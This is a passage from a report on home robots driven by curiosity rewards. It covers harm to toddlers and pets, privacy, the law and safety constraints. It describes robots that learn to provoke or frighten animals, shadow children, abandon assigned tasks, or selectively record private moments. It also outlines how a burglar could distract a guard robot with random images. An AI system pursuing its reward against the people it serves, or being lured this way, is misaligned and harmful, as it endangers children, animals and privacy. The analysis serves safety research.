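| It provokes a child or an animal to get a reaction | Inferred from the reward formulas |
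| Its movements frighten an animal | Documented, but for robots without an intrinsic reward |

A robot that spends more time near people will have more accidents, even if it moves just as carefully. Suppose a household robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bumping into someone in each minute it spends within their reach. If its chores bring it that close for ten minutes a day, it will bump into someone about once every three years. If it follows a person around for three hours a day, it will do so six or seven times a year.

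The danger of a bump depends on the robot. A vacuum cleaner that weighs 4 kilograms and moves at 0.3 metres per second has a kinetic energy of about 0.2 joules. A 30-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 metre per second has 15 joules, and it can also fall on someone.

A robot can cause an accident while standing still. The curious agent in the scanned interiors sought out doorways, possibly because a doorway gives a view into two rooms. In a real flat, someone carrying a tray might not see a low robot in a doorway and might trip over it.

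### Why toddlers and pets are the likeliest targets

Toddlers and pets score highly on all the rewards described so far. They are hard to predict, and they turn up under tables and inside cardboard boxes, so a robot that records postures and positions keeps seeing new combinations. When a toddler learns to open drawers, a robot rewarded for learning progress has something new to learn. Toddlers and pets also tend to react more visibly to a beep than an adult who is reading, which increases the robot's empowerment.

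A one-year-old can't switch the robot off or shut the door on it, as an annoyed adult can, and when they sit on the floor their face is not far above a small robot. A baby in a playpen, an old dog with bad hips or a rabbit in a hutch can't get away from it the way a healthy cat can by jumping onto a wardrobe.

Running away may not help a cat either, because a robot rewarded for prediction error or novelty gets more reward from a cat that bolts and hides than from one that stays on the sofa. None of the rewards measures whether the cat is frightened. The robot may even learn to make the cat run, just as it may learn to wake a sleeping cat by beeping.

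### How dogs and cats react to robots

Researchers have studied how dogs react to robots, although none of these robots had an intrinsic reward. *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare* (Zhang and Smith, 2026) cites a survey of owners whose dogs had met delivery robots during a grocery delivery trial. Of 212 dogs, about 17 per cent reacted badly the first time, for example by retreating or barking intensely. Some stayed afraid, and some owners began to avoid narrow pavements where the robots often drove. One dog approached a stationary robot to investigate it, then became frightened and aggressive when the robot suddenly moved off.

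Zhang and Smith then tested one dog, an 11-month-old shepherd mix who was already afraid of delivery robots. A robot 25 centimetres long drove past her at home six times. On every other pass, it curved away when it was about 60 centimetres from her. Dogs use curved approaches to reduce tension with each other, so the researchers expected the curve to calm her.

| Pass | Path | Strongest reaction | Time until she took a treat |
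|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight | Retreated, then approached from behind | 30 seconds |
| 2 | Curved | Fled | 37 seconds |
| 3 | Straight | Watched | 12 seconds |
| 4 | Curved | Froze and retreated | 22 seconds |
| 5 | Straight | Watched briefly | None |
| 6 | Curved | Watched briefly | None |

Driving past the dog in a curve seems to have made things worse. The robot could only drive the curve in segments, stopping and turning on the spot between them, and Zhang and Smith suspect that these abrupt movements frightened the dog. The curved pass also took about two seconds longer, and a test with one dog can't show whether the movements or the extra time mattered. A curious robot might well move in a similar way, stopping to look, turning and coming closer.

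By the fifth pass the dog hardly reacted, which is reassuring if a robot always drives past in the same way. But a robot with a novelty reward might keep changing how it approached her, which would give her less chance to get used to it.

*The Robodog Project* (Rohr, 2025) used a larger machine, the four-legged Unitree Go2. Twelve dogs took part, according to Robophilosophy's *The Robodog Project is Done*. Each went through six one-minute phases in which the robot stood, walked or jumped, with and without a 3D-printed dog's head. Most of the dogs were cautious but not aggressive. They approached the robot more when it was moving, especially when it walked away from them. Dogs also barked, hid and avoided the robot's front mainly while it moved. Moving straight towards a dog would therefore be a poor way for a robot to approach it.

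Trained dogs may be calmer around robots. Verdict reports that in a first test by the charity Guide Dogs and the manufacturer Starship, guide dogs treated delivery robots like any other street obstacle.

A robot's sounds can upset a dog too. *Stress-Related Behaviors in Companion Dogs Exposed to Common Household Noises* (Grigg, Chou and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 386 dog owners. Appliances such as vacuum cleaners and washing machines caused a reaction in 69 dogs and an extreme reaction in 12. Beeping devices such as smoke detectors and phones caused a reaction in 112 and an extreme reaction in 34, so a robot that learned to beep at a dog would be using the more upsetting kind of sound.

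The owner may not notice that anything is wrong. Grigg and colleagues also analysed online videos of dogs reacting to household noises, and found that most of the people in them were amused and hardly any expressed concern for the dog. An owner who is laughing at a barking dog is unlikely to switch the robot off. Robot vacuum cleaners featured in 48 per cent of 79 short clips from compilations, but people share such clips because they find them funny, so we can't infer from them how often robot vacuums frighten dogs.

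There is less evidence on cats. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (2024) describes Cat Royale, an art project in which a robot offered cats over 500 play activities in a purpose-built enclosure. Artists, a roboticist and experts in animal behaviour worked in the background to keep the cats safe and well. A cat at home with a curious robot would usually have no such supervision.

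### A robot that leaves its task

Adults can say what bothers them about a curious robot, and three pieces of research have asked them. Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, began with a simple model. A robot has to look into one of eight boxes and report what it contains. Its reward at each step is

total reward = intrinsic reward + task reward − cost of the step

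The robot receives the task reward once, when it reports, and the intrinsic reward each time it looks into a box for the first time. If the task reward is larger than the intrinsic reward and both are much larger than the penalty for a step, the robot fetches the answer immediately. If the intrinsic reward is larger, it looks into all eight boxes first. If the two are almost equal and some actions carry larger penalties than others, it makes one or more detours on the way.

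Even the most curious version of this robot eventually reports, because each box gives an intrinsic reward only once. If one of the boxes contained a cat and the robot were rewarded for prediction error, it might never report.

The researchers then filmed a real robot, a Mayfield Kuri, making such detours, and showed the videos to 264 people in three online surveys, the first two with 72 participants each and the third with 120. Every participant rated all the versions in their survey on five-point scales. The table gives the average ratings from the third survey, in which the robot sometimes explained why it had checked an extra box.

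| What the robot did | Curiosity | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Only its task | 2.80 | 4.36 |
| Detour without comment | 3.98 | 3.42 |
| Detour, then reported what it had found | 4.10 | 3.53 |
| Detour, then said it had been curious | 4.42 | 3.58 |
| Detour, then said it might be useful to know | 4.23 | 3.76 |

A single detour lowered the robot's competence rating by almost a full point, and the best explanation restored only about a third of that. Participants also liked the robot less after any detour and found it more intrusive. In the second survey, the detour was sometimes useful because the user needed that box next. Participants then rated the robot's competence at 3.79, compared with 3.56 when the detour led to nothing.

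These participants were watching a robot inspect boxes in somebody else's office. People might find it considerably more intrusive if the robot inspected them.

In *The Case of the Curious Robot*, Weatherwax (2021) showed thirty people animated videos of a Kuri robot passing a box in an office corridor, and varied how much curiosity the robot showed. The robot ignored the box, glanced at it, circled it with three pauses, or circled it twice with seven pauses. For some participants the robot was on its way to collect a letter, and for others it had finished work and was returning to its charger.

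A glance didn't make people like the robot less, but longer inspections did, especially when the robot had work to do. Between the third and fourth levels of curiosity, the average likability rating fell from 5.47 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale when the robot was on duty, but only from 5.42 to 5.12 when it was off duty. The scene with the box was the same in both cases, so people seem to have objected mainly to the neglect of the task. This might suggest that a robot should explore when it is off duty, though in a home that could be the evening, when the whole family is there.

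The levels are harder to compare because the videos also differed in length. The video with the most curious robot lasted 126 seconds and the one with the glance lasted 38, so viewers' impatience may explain part of the drop.

In a second experiment, Weatherwax told 64 people that they would see a "curious", "learning" or "autonomous" robot that delivered mail. Those who expected a curious robot found that the more curious behaviour matched their expectations better. But the label didn't significantly improve their ratings of the robot as a worker or as a social agent. One participant wondered whether the robot would also stop to investigate people standing around.

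Tolerance may also depend on the place. Weatherwax cites a study of a hospital delivery robot that staff in a maternity ward welcomed but staff in a trauma unit sabotaged and shut in closets.

*Investigating LLM-Driven Curiosity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from another experiment. Twenty people were each asked to make a pizza or a gin and tonic with a two-armed robot controlled by a language model. Each person did this twice, once with a version of the robot whose written instructions gave it "the curiosity of a little child". This version asked people for their names and preferences, and shook or poked containers to find out what was inside.

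Fourteen participants preferred the curious version and four preferred the other, although working with the curious robot took longer (an average of 9 minutes 55 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 39 seconds) and participants rated it as more effort. Those who preferred the other version found the extra questions inefficient and distracting.

The difference from the earlier studies may come from the robot's instructions to put the person's wishes before its curiosity. The robot also usually explained what it was about to do. It had no intrinsic reward, so nothing it discovered could make it more likely to keep asking or poking. Most participants had worked with robots before, and they used this one for only a few minutes. One participant pointed out that a robot that shakes things to learn about them might shake a pan of hot oil.

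### Crowds

In public places, people and novelty-seeking robots can attract each other. People stop to look at an unusual robot, and a robot with an intrinsic reward may get more of that reward from a group than from an empty corridor. If two people a minute stop to watch and each stays for three minutes, an average of six people will be standing around the robot. If the robot turns towards whoever moves and this makes people stay for five minutes, the average rises to ten.

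A robot's interest in people may last longer at a railway station than at home, because a family gradually becomes familiar while new strangers keep arriving. A crowd that gathers around the robot could block an exit even if the robot takes up little space. Nobody seems to have measured this feedback between a curious robot and a crowd.

Children's behaviour towards ordinary robots suggests how unwanted attention could start. In one shopping mall, children repeatedly blocked a social robot's path, insulted it and sometimes kicked or punched it. Researchers interviewed 23 of the children, aged five to nine, who had seriously abused the robot. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed the abuse, and most saw the robot as human-like. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

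*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* describes a robot that estimated when children were likely to abuse it and moved away beforehand, which reduced the abuse. A robot rewarded for prediction error would have a reason to stay, because children who push it and block its path are hard to predict. Staying would also give the children the reactions they were looking for.

A similar loop could develop between a robot and a dog. *What Are You or Who Are You?* (Gergely, Petró et al., 2013) found that dogs looked longer at a self-moving object that responded to them than at one that moved mechanically. A robot that learned to respond to a dog might therefore get more attention from it, and so more reward.

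Robots don't always attract attention. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports an experiment in a public place in which 388 people ignored a small humanoid robot called Nao, while only 17 ignored a human in the same role. Several young adults stole from the robot or touched it aggressively, and its requests to stop had mixed results. People's initial curiosity about robots changes as they get used to them. If people lose interest in a robot that is still drawn to them, it may keep approaching them when they would rather be left alone.

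### Distracting a robot on purpose

If unpredictable things attract a robot, people can try to use them to lure it away from its work. A burglar, for example, might hold a phone showing random images up to a window to keep a guard robot in the wrong room. The errand in the first section takes 600 steps and earns a reward of 1. If curiosity has a weight of 0.01, and ignoring discounting, a distraction that gives the robot more than about 0.17 of intrinsic reward per step for 600 steps is worth more than the errand.

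The burglar would have to choose images that suit the robot's reward. Random noise could hold the attention of a robot rewarded for prediction error. If the robot were rewarded for learning progress, the burglar would need patterns it could learn, and a new one each time it had learned the last.

Distracting a robot should work best if it continues to learn after the sale, because new rewards can still change its behaviour. If the manufacturer has frozen the robot's policy, a distraction will work only if it resembles something the robot learned to approach during training.

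Researchers have distracted curious agents many times in simulation, with the television in the maze and with random photographs. There seems to be no published demonstration of a deliberate attack like this on a physical robot. The closest case is Aqua, which followed Girdhar when he swam into its view as a test. Someone with worse intentions could presumably have led it away the same way. The robots in the gallery wall are a counterexample, because visitors wanted their attention but, by the artists' account, couldn't keep it for long.

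### What safety standards cover

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that help people at home. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, and requires manufacturers to reduce the risk from each hazard to an acceptable level. It mainly addresses harm to people but also covers harm to pets where appropriate. The hazards it lists include incorrect decisions by the robot.

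In mid-2026, the second edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was in its final draft and awaiting approval. According to its summary, the draft extends the scope to service robots in both personal and commercial use. It sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people, and it also covers functional safety, the reliability of protective functions such as an emergency stop.

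The summary does not mention robots that decide to approach someone. A manufacturer could treat such an approach as an incorrect decision under the 2014 edition. But a robot that follows a toddler all afternoon is doing what it is rewarded for, and it may never hit the child hard enough to exceed a force limit.

Humanoids can also fall over if an emergency stop cuts their power. In 2025, ISO was working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, only for industrial robots that have to balance actively. ISO 10218, which also applies to industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011 in early 2025, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025).

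European law comes closer to addressing robots that decide for themselves what to approach. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which was due to apply from January 2027, requires that machines whose behaviour changes through learning do not act beyond their defined task and movement space. Following the cat seems to fall outside the task of a robot sold to tidy up. But the regulation exempts many household appliances, and a manufacturer could define the robot's task broadly enough to include exploring the home.

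## Privacy when the most interesting thing in the house is a person

Any home robot with a camera and an internet connection carries some risk to privacy, because somebody outside the home may see the pictures. An intrinsic reward could increase this risk, since the robot chooses where to point its camera and may choose people. If it can't store everything, it may keep only the unusual moments. It also has to remember what people normally do to recognize what is new.

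### What a curious robot would keep

Suppose a robot's camera runs for 1,000 minutes a day, people are visible in 100 of them, and the robot has room for only a few one-minute clips. If it picks clips at random, people will appear in 10 per cent of them. If it is five times as likely to keep a minute with people as an empty one, the 100 minutes with people count as 500 and the 900 empty minutes still count as 900. People then appear in 500 of every 1,400 clips, or about 36 per cent. The general formula is

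share of clips with people = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where p is the share of minutes in which people are visible, and k is how many times as likely the robot is to keep such a minute.

Curiosity can raise p as well as k. If the robot follows people around and they are visible for 300 minutes instead of 100, their share of the clips rises to 68 per cent.

The effect is larger for rare moments, which are often the ones people are least willing to share. Suppose two of the 100 minutes with people contain something unusual, such as a quarrel or a fall in the bathroom, and the robot keeps ten clips a day. If it chose clips at random, it would keep one of these unusual minutes about every 50 days. If it is instead 50 times as likely to keep an unusual minute as an empty one, and five times as likely to keep any other minute with people, it will keep about two unusual minutes every three days.

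All these figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured k for a home robot. It may not be above 1. If a curtain moves during half of the empty minutes, and a robot that scores clips by raw prediction error is ten times as likely to keep a clip of the moving curtain as one of a still room, people's share falls to 9 per cent. As with attention, a better filter for irreducible noise would increase people's share.

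### Robots that remember what surprised them

Researchers have built robot memories that select in this way, although the systems only decide what to store and don't steer the robot. Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026), in *Worth Remembering*, wanted a robot to answer questions about things it had seen much earlier. Their program turns the latest 64 video frames into 1,024 numbers with V-JEPA 2, a network trained on a large body of video. It then calculates

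surprise = average over all the numbers of |z − μ| / σ

where z is the current value of one of the numbers, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the last 64 values. When the surprise peaks above a threshold, the robot stores eight frames. Gorlo and colleagues chose V-JEPA 2 partly because it ignores things like leaves in the wind.

The robot stored 1.7 per cent of all frames, or 1.28 episodes a minute. It answered 79.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent when it stored the same amount at random and 71.1 per cent without any episodes. One question was about the colour of the hat worn by a person who had opened a door for the robot. It could answer because it had stored that moment as surprising.

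At the same rate, a household robot would store about 1,280 episodes in a 1,000-minute day. Dividing by σ, the recent variation, also makes the robot more sensitive in a quiet home. A change of 0.5 scores 5 when σ is 0.1, but only 0.5 when σ is 1. A man who opens a letter after sitting still for a while could therefore trigger a recording that he wouldn't trigger at a party.

*Dreamcatcher* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA 2 to predict the next stretch of video and keeps the parts that were predicted badly. In a kitchen scene, the program gave high scores to moving hands and lower ones to the background. But not all movement is hard to predict. In the paper's example, somebody chopping vegetables changes much of the picture while repeating the same motion. A good world model predicts that motion, so the program can drop most of it, leaving pictures of people doing something out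 of the ordinary.

Their memory fades, but not completely. The share of a scene that it keeps after time a is

r(a) = ρ + (1 − ρ)·exp(−a/T)

where T sets the speed of forgetting and ρ is a floor of 30 per cent. This lets the system answer questions about the distant past, and they name robots as one possible use. In a home, it would also mean that part of every scene stayed in memory indefinitely, unless somebody deleted it.

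Engineers have a good reason to select what to store by how surprising it is. In tests on long videos, *Cambrian-S* (2025) found that prediction error was consistently a better guide than the difference between neighbouring frames.

### What the robot has to know about a household

A robot with a novelty reward can reveal a household's habits even if it stores no pictures. If the spare bed has been empty on 99 mornings out of 100, a guest asleep in it earns the robot a large reward. Anyone who read a log of the time and room of each reward could work out when the family had visitors.

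Uploading the robot's log might reveal private information even if the log is encrypted. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security, the size and timing of encrypted messages from robot vacuums can reveal when they clean and what the household's routines are. If a curious robot uploaded a clip whenever something surprised it, the traffic would also reveal when the routine had been broken. Sending the same amount of data every hour would hide this but use some extra bandwidth.

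Deleting a robot's memory of a guest might also make it follow her more. Suppose the robot earns a novelty reward of 1/√N the Nth time it sees someone. Its 400th sighting of a guest earns 0.05. If she then asks the owner to delete everything about her, the count restarts and the next sighting earns 1. An engineer could avoid this by removing the reward for seeing her, but the robot would then need to keep enough data to recognise her.

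### When a fleet uploads its failures

Manufacturers can't send every image from every home to their servers, so robots that supply training data have to select. In the method described in *Sampling Training Data for Continual Learning Between Robots and the Cloud* (2020), it works like this:

1. The robot takes an image at intervals, for example every 30 seconds.
2. Its recognition network guesses what the image shows.
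3. If the guess matches a list of things the current model handles badly, the robot saves the image in a small cache.
4. At the end of the day it uploads the cache, and a person or a trusted program labels the images.
5. The company retrains the network and sends it back to the robots.

*Data Games* (2023) extends this to a fleet that tries to collect a particular mix of images, such as equal numbers from every class. That target alone can raise the share of images showing people. If people are one of four classes and appear in 10 per cent of what the robots see, an equal mix makes them 25 per cent of the uploads.

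A fleet could also select clips by how surprising they are. Each robot would receive the same world model, rank the day's clips by prediction error and upload those with the largest errors. This needs no list of classes, and it finds failures nobody thought to look for. But the model would fail most often in homes that differ from the ones it had learned from. Suppose one home in a hundred has a wheelchair user, and clips from those homes are ten times as likely to be uploaded. They would then make up about 9 per cent of uploads instead of 1 per cent. This would improve the robot for wheelchair users, but only by showing more of their private lives to the company's staff. After retraining, the model would predict wheelchairs better, and the uploads would shift to other unusual households.

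### What makers' policies describe

No home robot maker seems to have published an account of choosing clips by surprise or prediction error. The closest thing is a policy of Ecovacs, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums, which the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE describes in *What your robot vacuum knows about you*. If the vacuum sees an object it can't identify, it takes a photo and asks the user for permission to send it. If the company's AI can't identify the object either, employees of its affiliates in China look at the photo. Ecovacs says its robots blur any area where they detect a human body.

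This selects images in which the model fails to name an object, not ones where it fails to predict what will happen next. The user also gets a question each time. A robot that asked permission for every surprising clip would soon annoy its owner, who might then agree to everything.

Ecovacs engineers described in *Ecovacs Robotics* (Bao and Lv, 2020) how they assembled training images for recognising things like shoes and cables. The camera took many nearly identical pictures in a row, so the team deleted the repeats. Even deleting repeats can favour pictures of people when they are in view, since an hour of an empty hall shrinks to a few pictures while a family's breakfast doesn't. Bao and Lv don't describe choosing images by how surprising they were.

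Other makers say they collect much less. Roborock's *User Experience Improvement Program* lists software versions, cleaning frequency, settings and crash logs, but no camera images. Matic Robots' *Privacy Policy* says the company collects no video or audio unless the owner authorises it during a support request.

Amazon's Astro can behave as if it were curious. According to Amazon, the owner can set it to watch for people it doesn't recognise, investigate, and send video to the cloud. But Astro does this by following a rule that the owner can switch on or off, and it gets no reward for meeting strangers.

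### Leaks, break-ins and hired robots

Home robots have exposed people's private lives in several cases. These cases show what can happen to the pictures a robot takes, but they aren't evidence of curiosity, because the cameras were running while the robots did other things.

The best-known case involves test versions of iRobot's Roomba J series. In a 2020 project, workers in Venezuela labelled images from people's homes to train the company's software. They shared at least 15 of the images in social media groups, including one of a minor and one of a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review revealed this in December 2022, then interviewed nearly a dozen testers for *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). The testers had received gift cards worth $30 to $120. Their agreement mentioned machine learning, but not that people outside the company would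 look at the images.

iRobot replied that all those filmed were paid data collectors or employees who had signed consent forms, and that no customer data was involved. One tester, who works in IT, thought the company had disclosed the recording responsibly, but he objected to the way it handled the images afterwards. The labellers needed only to see furniture and other objects. Had the robots sent the clips they found most surprising, there would probably have been more people in them.

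In 2024, Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* drew attention to Ecovacs's use of customer data. Ecovacs says in *Can Robot Vacuum Cameras Be Hacked?* that it collects images and videos for research only if customers agree when asking for support or join an improvement plan.

Outsiders can also gain access to a robot's camera without anyone's agreement. In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, but DJI's servers gave him owner access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which let him watch through their cameras, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune. DJI acknowledged that its servers had failed to check permissions and issued two patches in February, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. The company said the connection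 had been encrypted throughout, but encryption didn't help once the server had accepted the wrong person as the owner. An intruder who gained access to a curious robot would be more likely to find its camera already pointing at somebody.

The newest case is a cleaning service that records on purpose. In July 2026, Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to homes in San Francisco, at first for 30 dollars an hour. An employee controls each robot from the company's office. Cameras on its head and wrists film the whole visit, and Tau uses the video to train its AI. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) summarises the terms:

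| Question | Tau's terms in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| How long does Tau keep the video? | Indefinitely, unless the customer asks for deletion |
| Does it blur faces? | No |
| Does it record sound? | No |
| Does the robot enter bedrooms and bathrooms? | Only if the customer opts in |
| Does Tau use facial recognition or sell the data? | No |
| Does deletion undo earlier training? | No |

Tau acknowledges that recording "is why the service is priced the way it is". Customers can't turn the cameras off during a visit, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*, and Tau asks them to shut pets away. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, pointed out in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the cameras might also capture bills and receipts. By November the company had completed a couple of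 hundred cleanings and charged $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Tau records everything, so its robots can't favour people when they record. A bias could still arise later if engineers picked the most surprising hours of video for training. Tau hopes to phase out its operators by 2028 or 2029, and robots cleaning thousands of homes without them would produce far more video than anyone could label.

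1X's policy for its humanoid NEO is less clear. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company saying owners can always opt out of helping to improve the robot. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that early buyers must let employees see into their homes through the robot's cameras, at times the owner chooses. Both can be true, since an operator can watch live video without the company using it for training. 1X also promises to blur people who don't want to appear.

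Many people dislike the recording itself, whatever happens to the footage later. In a survey reported in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026), 78 per cent of participants were uncomfortable with robots capturing clear images of private information.

### What European law asks of the robot's maker

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to any recording in which somebody is identifiable, but exempts people who use data purely for personal or household purposes. An owner is normally exempt if the robot films only the living room and the video stays at home. A manufacturer that takes the video to train its own models is not exempt and becomes a *controller*, the party that decides why and how to use the data and is legally responsible for it. iRobot's test agreement named iRobot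 as the controller.

A data controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and no more than those purposes require. It must delete or anonymize the data once it no longer needs it. A curiosity reward has no term for these limits. If a quarrel and a stuck door are equally surprising, the robot gets the same reward for filming either, though only footage of the door may help it clean.

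The controller also needs a legal basis. Consent is the obvious one, but it has to come from each person whose data the company uses on that basis, and they must be free to refuse. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs an anti-surveillance group, told MIT Technology Review that iRobot's agreement left a single tester to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home". A dinner guest does not consent by sitting down. She could agree at the door, but if she refused, the robot would have to stop filming her or the host would have to switch it off. In guidelines adopted in 2020, European data protection authorities doubted for similar reasons that consent could often justify video surveillance.

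A company might rely on its *legitimate interests* instead. It then has to show that it needs the data, and that its interest in a better robot isn't outweighed by the interests of the people filmed. The law gives children's interests particular weight. Because toddlers are among the most likely targets of a curious robot, its maker would find it especially hard to justify relying on legitimate interests. The GDPR's rule on children's consent, which sets the age at 16 unless a country lowers it to as little as 13, concerns online services offered directly to children, so it doesn't settle much about a toddler filmed at home. Her parents would normally have to decide for her, and if she is visiting, the robot's owner can't do it for them.

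People also have a right to know who is recording them and why. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined the privacy policies of companies that sell home cameras, and separated what the law requires such policies to include from what is only recommended. A policy must identify the controller, but a passage on bystanders' privacy is only a recommendation from the 2020 guidelines. Visitors rarely read the privacy policy for someone else's robot vacuum. iRobot's test robots had a sticker with a recording notice, which visitors could at least see.

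In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that the household exemption didn't cover a Czech man whose security camera filmed the public footpath outside his house. The same reasoning could apply to a robot that stores video of the street. A busy pavement is full of unpredictable movement, so a novelty-seeking robot might well stay at the window, and its owner could become responsible for recordings he never asked for.

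Robots that work in public don't have this exemption. Their operators usually can't ask every passer-by for consent, so they have to rely on another legal basis and put up clear notices. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* says its cars use recordings from their external cameras to learn to recognise things like lane lines and traffic lights, and that it doesn't link these recordings to the customer's account. Pedestrians get less protection from this than customers do, because their faces may still appear in the recordings.

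In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. They would still have to show necessity, consider children's interests and give people an unconditional right to object. A robot maker in late 2026 therefore has to answer much the same questions under the existing text as under the proposed one.

American law offers less protection, and much of it varies by state. California's privacy act, for example, covers only businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million or trade in personal data on a large scale. Tau had raised $2.6 million when it launched and says it doesn't sell data, so it is probably exempt. Its customers and their guests would then depend mainly on the company's promises.

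### Whether exploration is a purpose

If a maker's policy said that the robot records "for exploration", European authorities would probably find this too vague. In a 2013 opinion, they said that phrases such as "improving users' experience" or "future research" are usually not specific enough without more detail. The 2020 guidelines reject "for your safety" for the same reason. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on exploration by a robot.

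Under the law, the company is supposed to say in advance what it wants the data for, but much of the value of a curious robot comes from collecting data before anyone knows how it will be used. Gorlo and colleagues justify storing surprising moments by arguing that a general-purpose robot's future tasks are typically unknown.

A narrower description might be acceptable, such as "The robot explores for its first two weeks to learn the floor plan and how the doors open, and then deletes the images." This specifies what the robot will learn and how long it will explore. It would also rule out most filming of people, which neither task requires. A company that wanted its robots to keep exploring could cite the GDPR's rules on scientific research, which allow broader purposes in return for safeguards, but it would have to convince a regulator that improving a product in thousands of private homes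 counts as research.

A company could partly settle whether its robot needs clips of people by training one version with them and one without, then comparing how well both do the chores. If the version trained without them tidied just as well, the company would have little reason to collect the clips. If that version kept bumping into people, the company would have a reason to record how people move, but little reason to keep images of their faces.

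## Limiting exploration around people and animals

Even if a robot's curiosity reward perfectly filters out irreducible noise, a cat can still be the most rewarding thing in the room. A maker who wants the robot to keep its distance therefore has to limit what it does near people and animals, whatever curiosity reward it uses. The maker can do this with a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh, or with a constraint, which holds regardless of the reward as long as the robot enforces it.

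### When a penalty is too small

Suppose a robot's intrinsic reward has a weight of β = 0.5, and the maker subtracts 0.3 for every step it spends within two metres of somebody. With invented rewards, its choices look like this:

| What the robot does | Intrinsic reward | After weighting | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores an empty room | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Stays close to an adult | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
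| Stays close to a playing child | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The penalty makes the empty room a better choice than the adult, but the robot still goes to the child. A penalty of 1 per step would be enough to keep it away from this child, but handing somebody a cup might take ten steps within two metres of them. The penalties would then total 10, and an errand worth 1 would no longer be worth doing.

Engineers can let the penalty vary with the situation. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), a paper on robots in crowds, rescales the part of the reward that protects personal space as the crowd gets denser. A maker could also cancel the intrinsic reward whenever somebody is within two metres. The robot would then get no intrinsic reward for coming that close to a child, but it could still follow the child at 2.1 metres.

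A distance limit, such as a rule against coming within two metres of a child, applies however much novelty reward the robot would get from the child. But it works only if the robot detects the child, and it doesn't prevent the robot from following the child at a distance.

### A limit on the average and a limit at every moment

The usual mathematical form of a constraint is the one that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use:

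maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_r is its expected total reward, J_c is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. The cost could be 1 for each time step the robot spends within two metres of a child.

Many training methods enforce the budget with a penalty that adjusts itself. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, update its weight λ as follows:

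λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η sets the size of each adjustment. If the robot exceeds its budget, λ grows. In the example, it would have to reach about 0.98 before the empty room became the better choice, and the engineer wouldn't need to know in advance how rewarding the child was.

Gong and colleagues compared this with fixed penalties in a simulation where a robot followed one person among 39 others.

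| Setting | Episodes with a collision with a person | Average distance from the person followed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that favour close following | 14.24% | 2.23 m |
| Limits that favour safety | 8.80% | 2.54 m |
| Fixed penalties, equal weights | 12.88% | 2.26 m |
| Fixed penalties, safety weight doubled | 12.80% | 2.28 m |

Changing the limits had a clear effect. Doubling the safety penalty had almost none, but a single doubling is a narrow test of penalties. The safer limits also made the robot lose the person it was following more often, in 10.08 per cent of episodes instead of 3.20.

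A robot can meet such a budget and still hit people, because the budget applies to the average. If it allows ten steps a day near a child, the robot can take none on nine days and a hundred on the tenth. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter form:

k(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every time t

where sₜ is the situation at time t. For the two-metre rule, k would be 2 minus the distance to the child in metres. A safety layer between the policy and the motors changes any action that would break the rule. An earlier version also weakened movements away from the boundary, so a robot that had come close found it hard to leave. The new version changes only movements towards it. The guarantee requires a perfect model of the robot and its constraints, and the tests were in simulation.

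A toddler can also break the two-metre rule by walking up to the robot. The robot can back away unless it is in a corner. A workable rule would forbid the robot from approaching people and require it to stop or move very slowly when someone approaches it.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer* that a robot can't guarantee it will always stay within a limit if it doesn't yet know how its body and surroundings behave. They instead try to make failures rare by letting a ready-made recovery controller take over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. Three simulated walking robots fell 21 to 255 times less often during training than with a standard method, though 8.7 per cent of one robot's recovery attempts still ended in a fall. In a home, a similar controller might move the robot away whenever it comes within three metres of a child.

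### Safe exploration on physical robots

Wendl and colleagues combined a curiosity bonus with a safety budget and tested the result on a real remote-controlled race car. Their method works as follows:

1. The car starts with a cautious policy that already keeps to the budget. It can come from a simulator or from recorded data.
2. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes that action and then drives cautiously.
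3. If the total is below the budget, the car takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.
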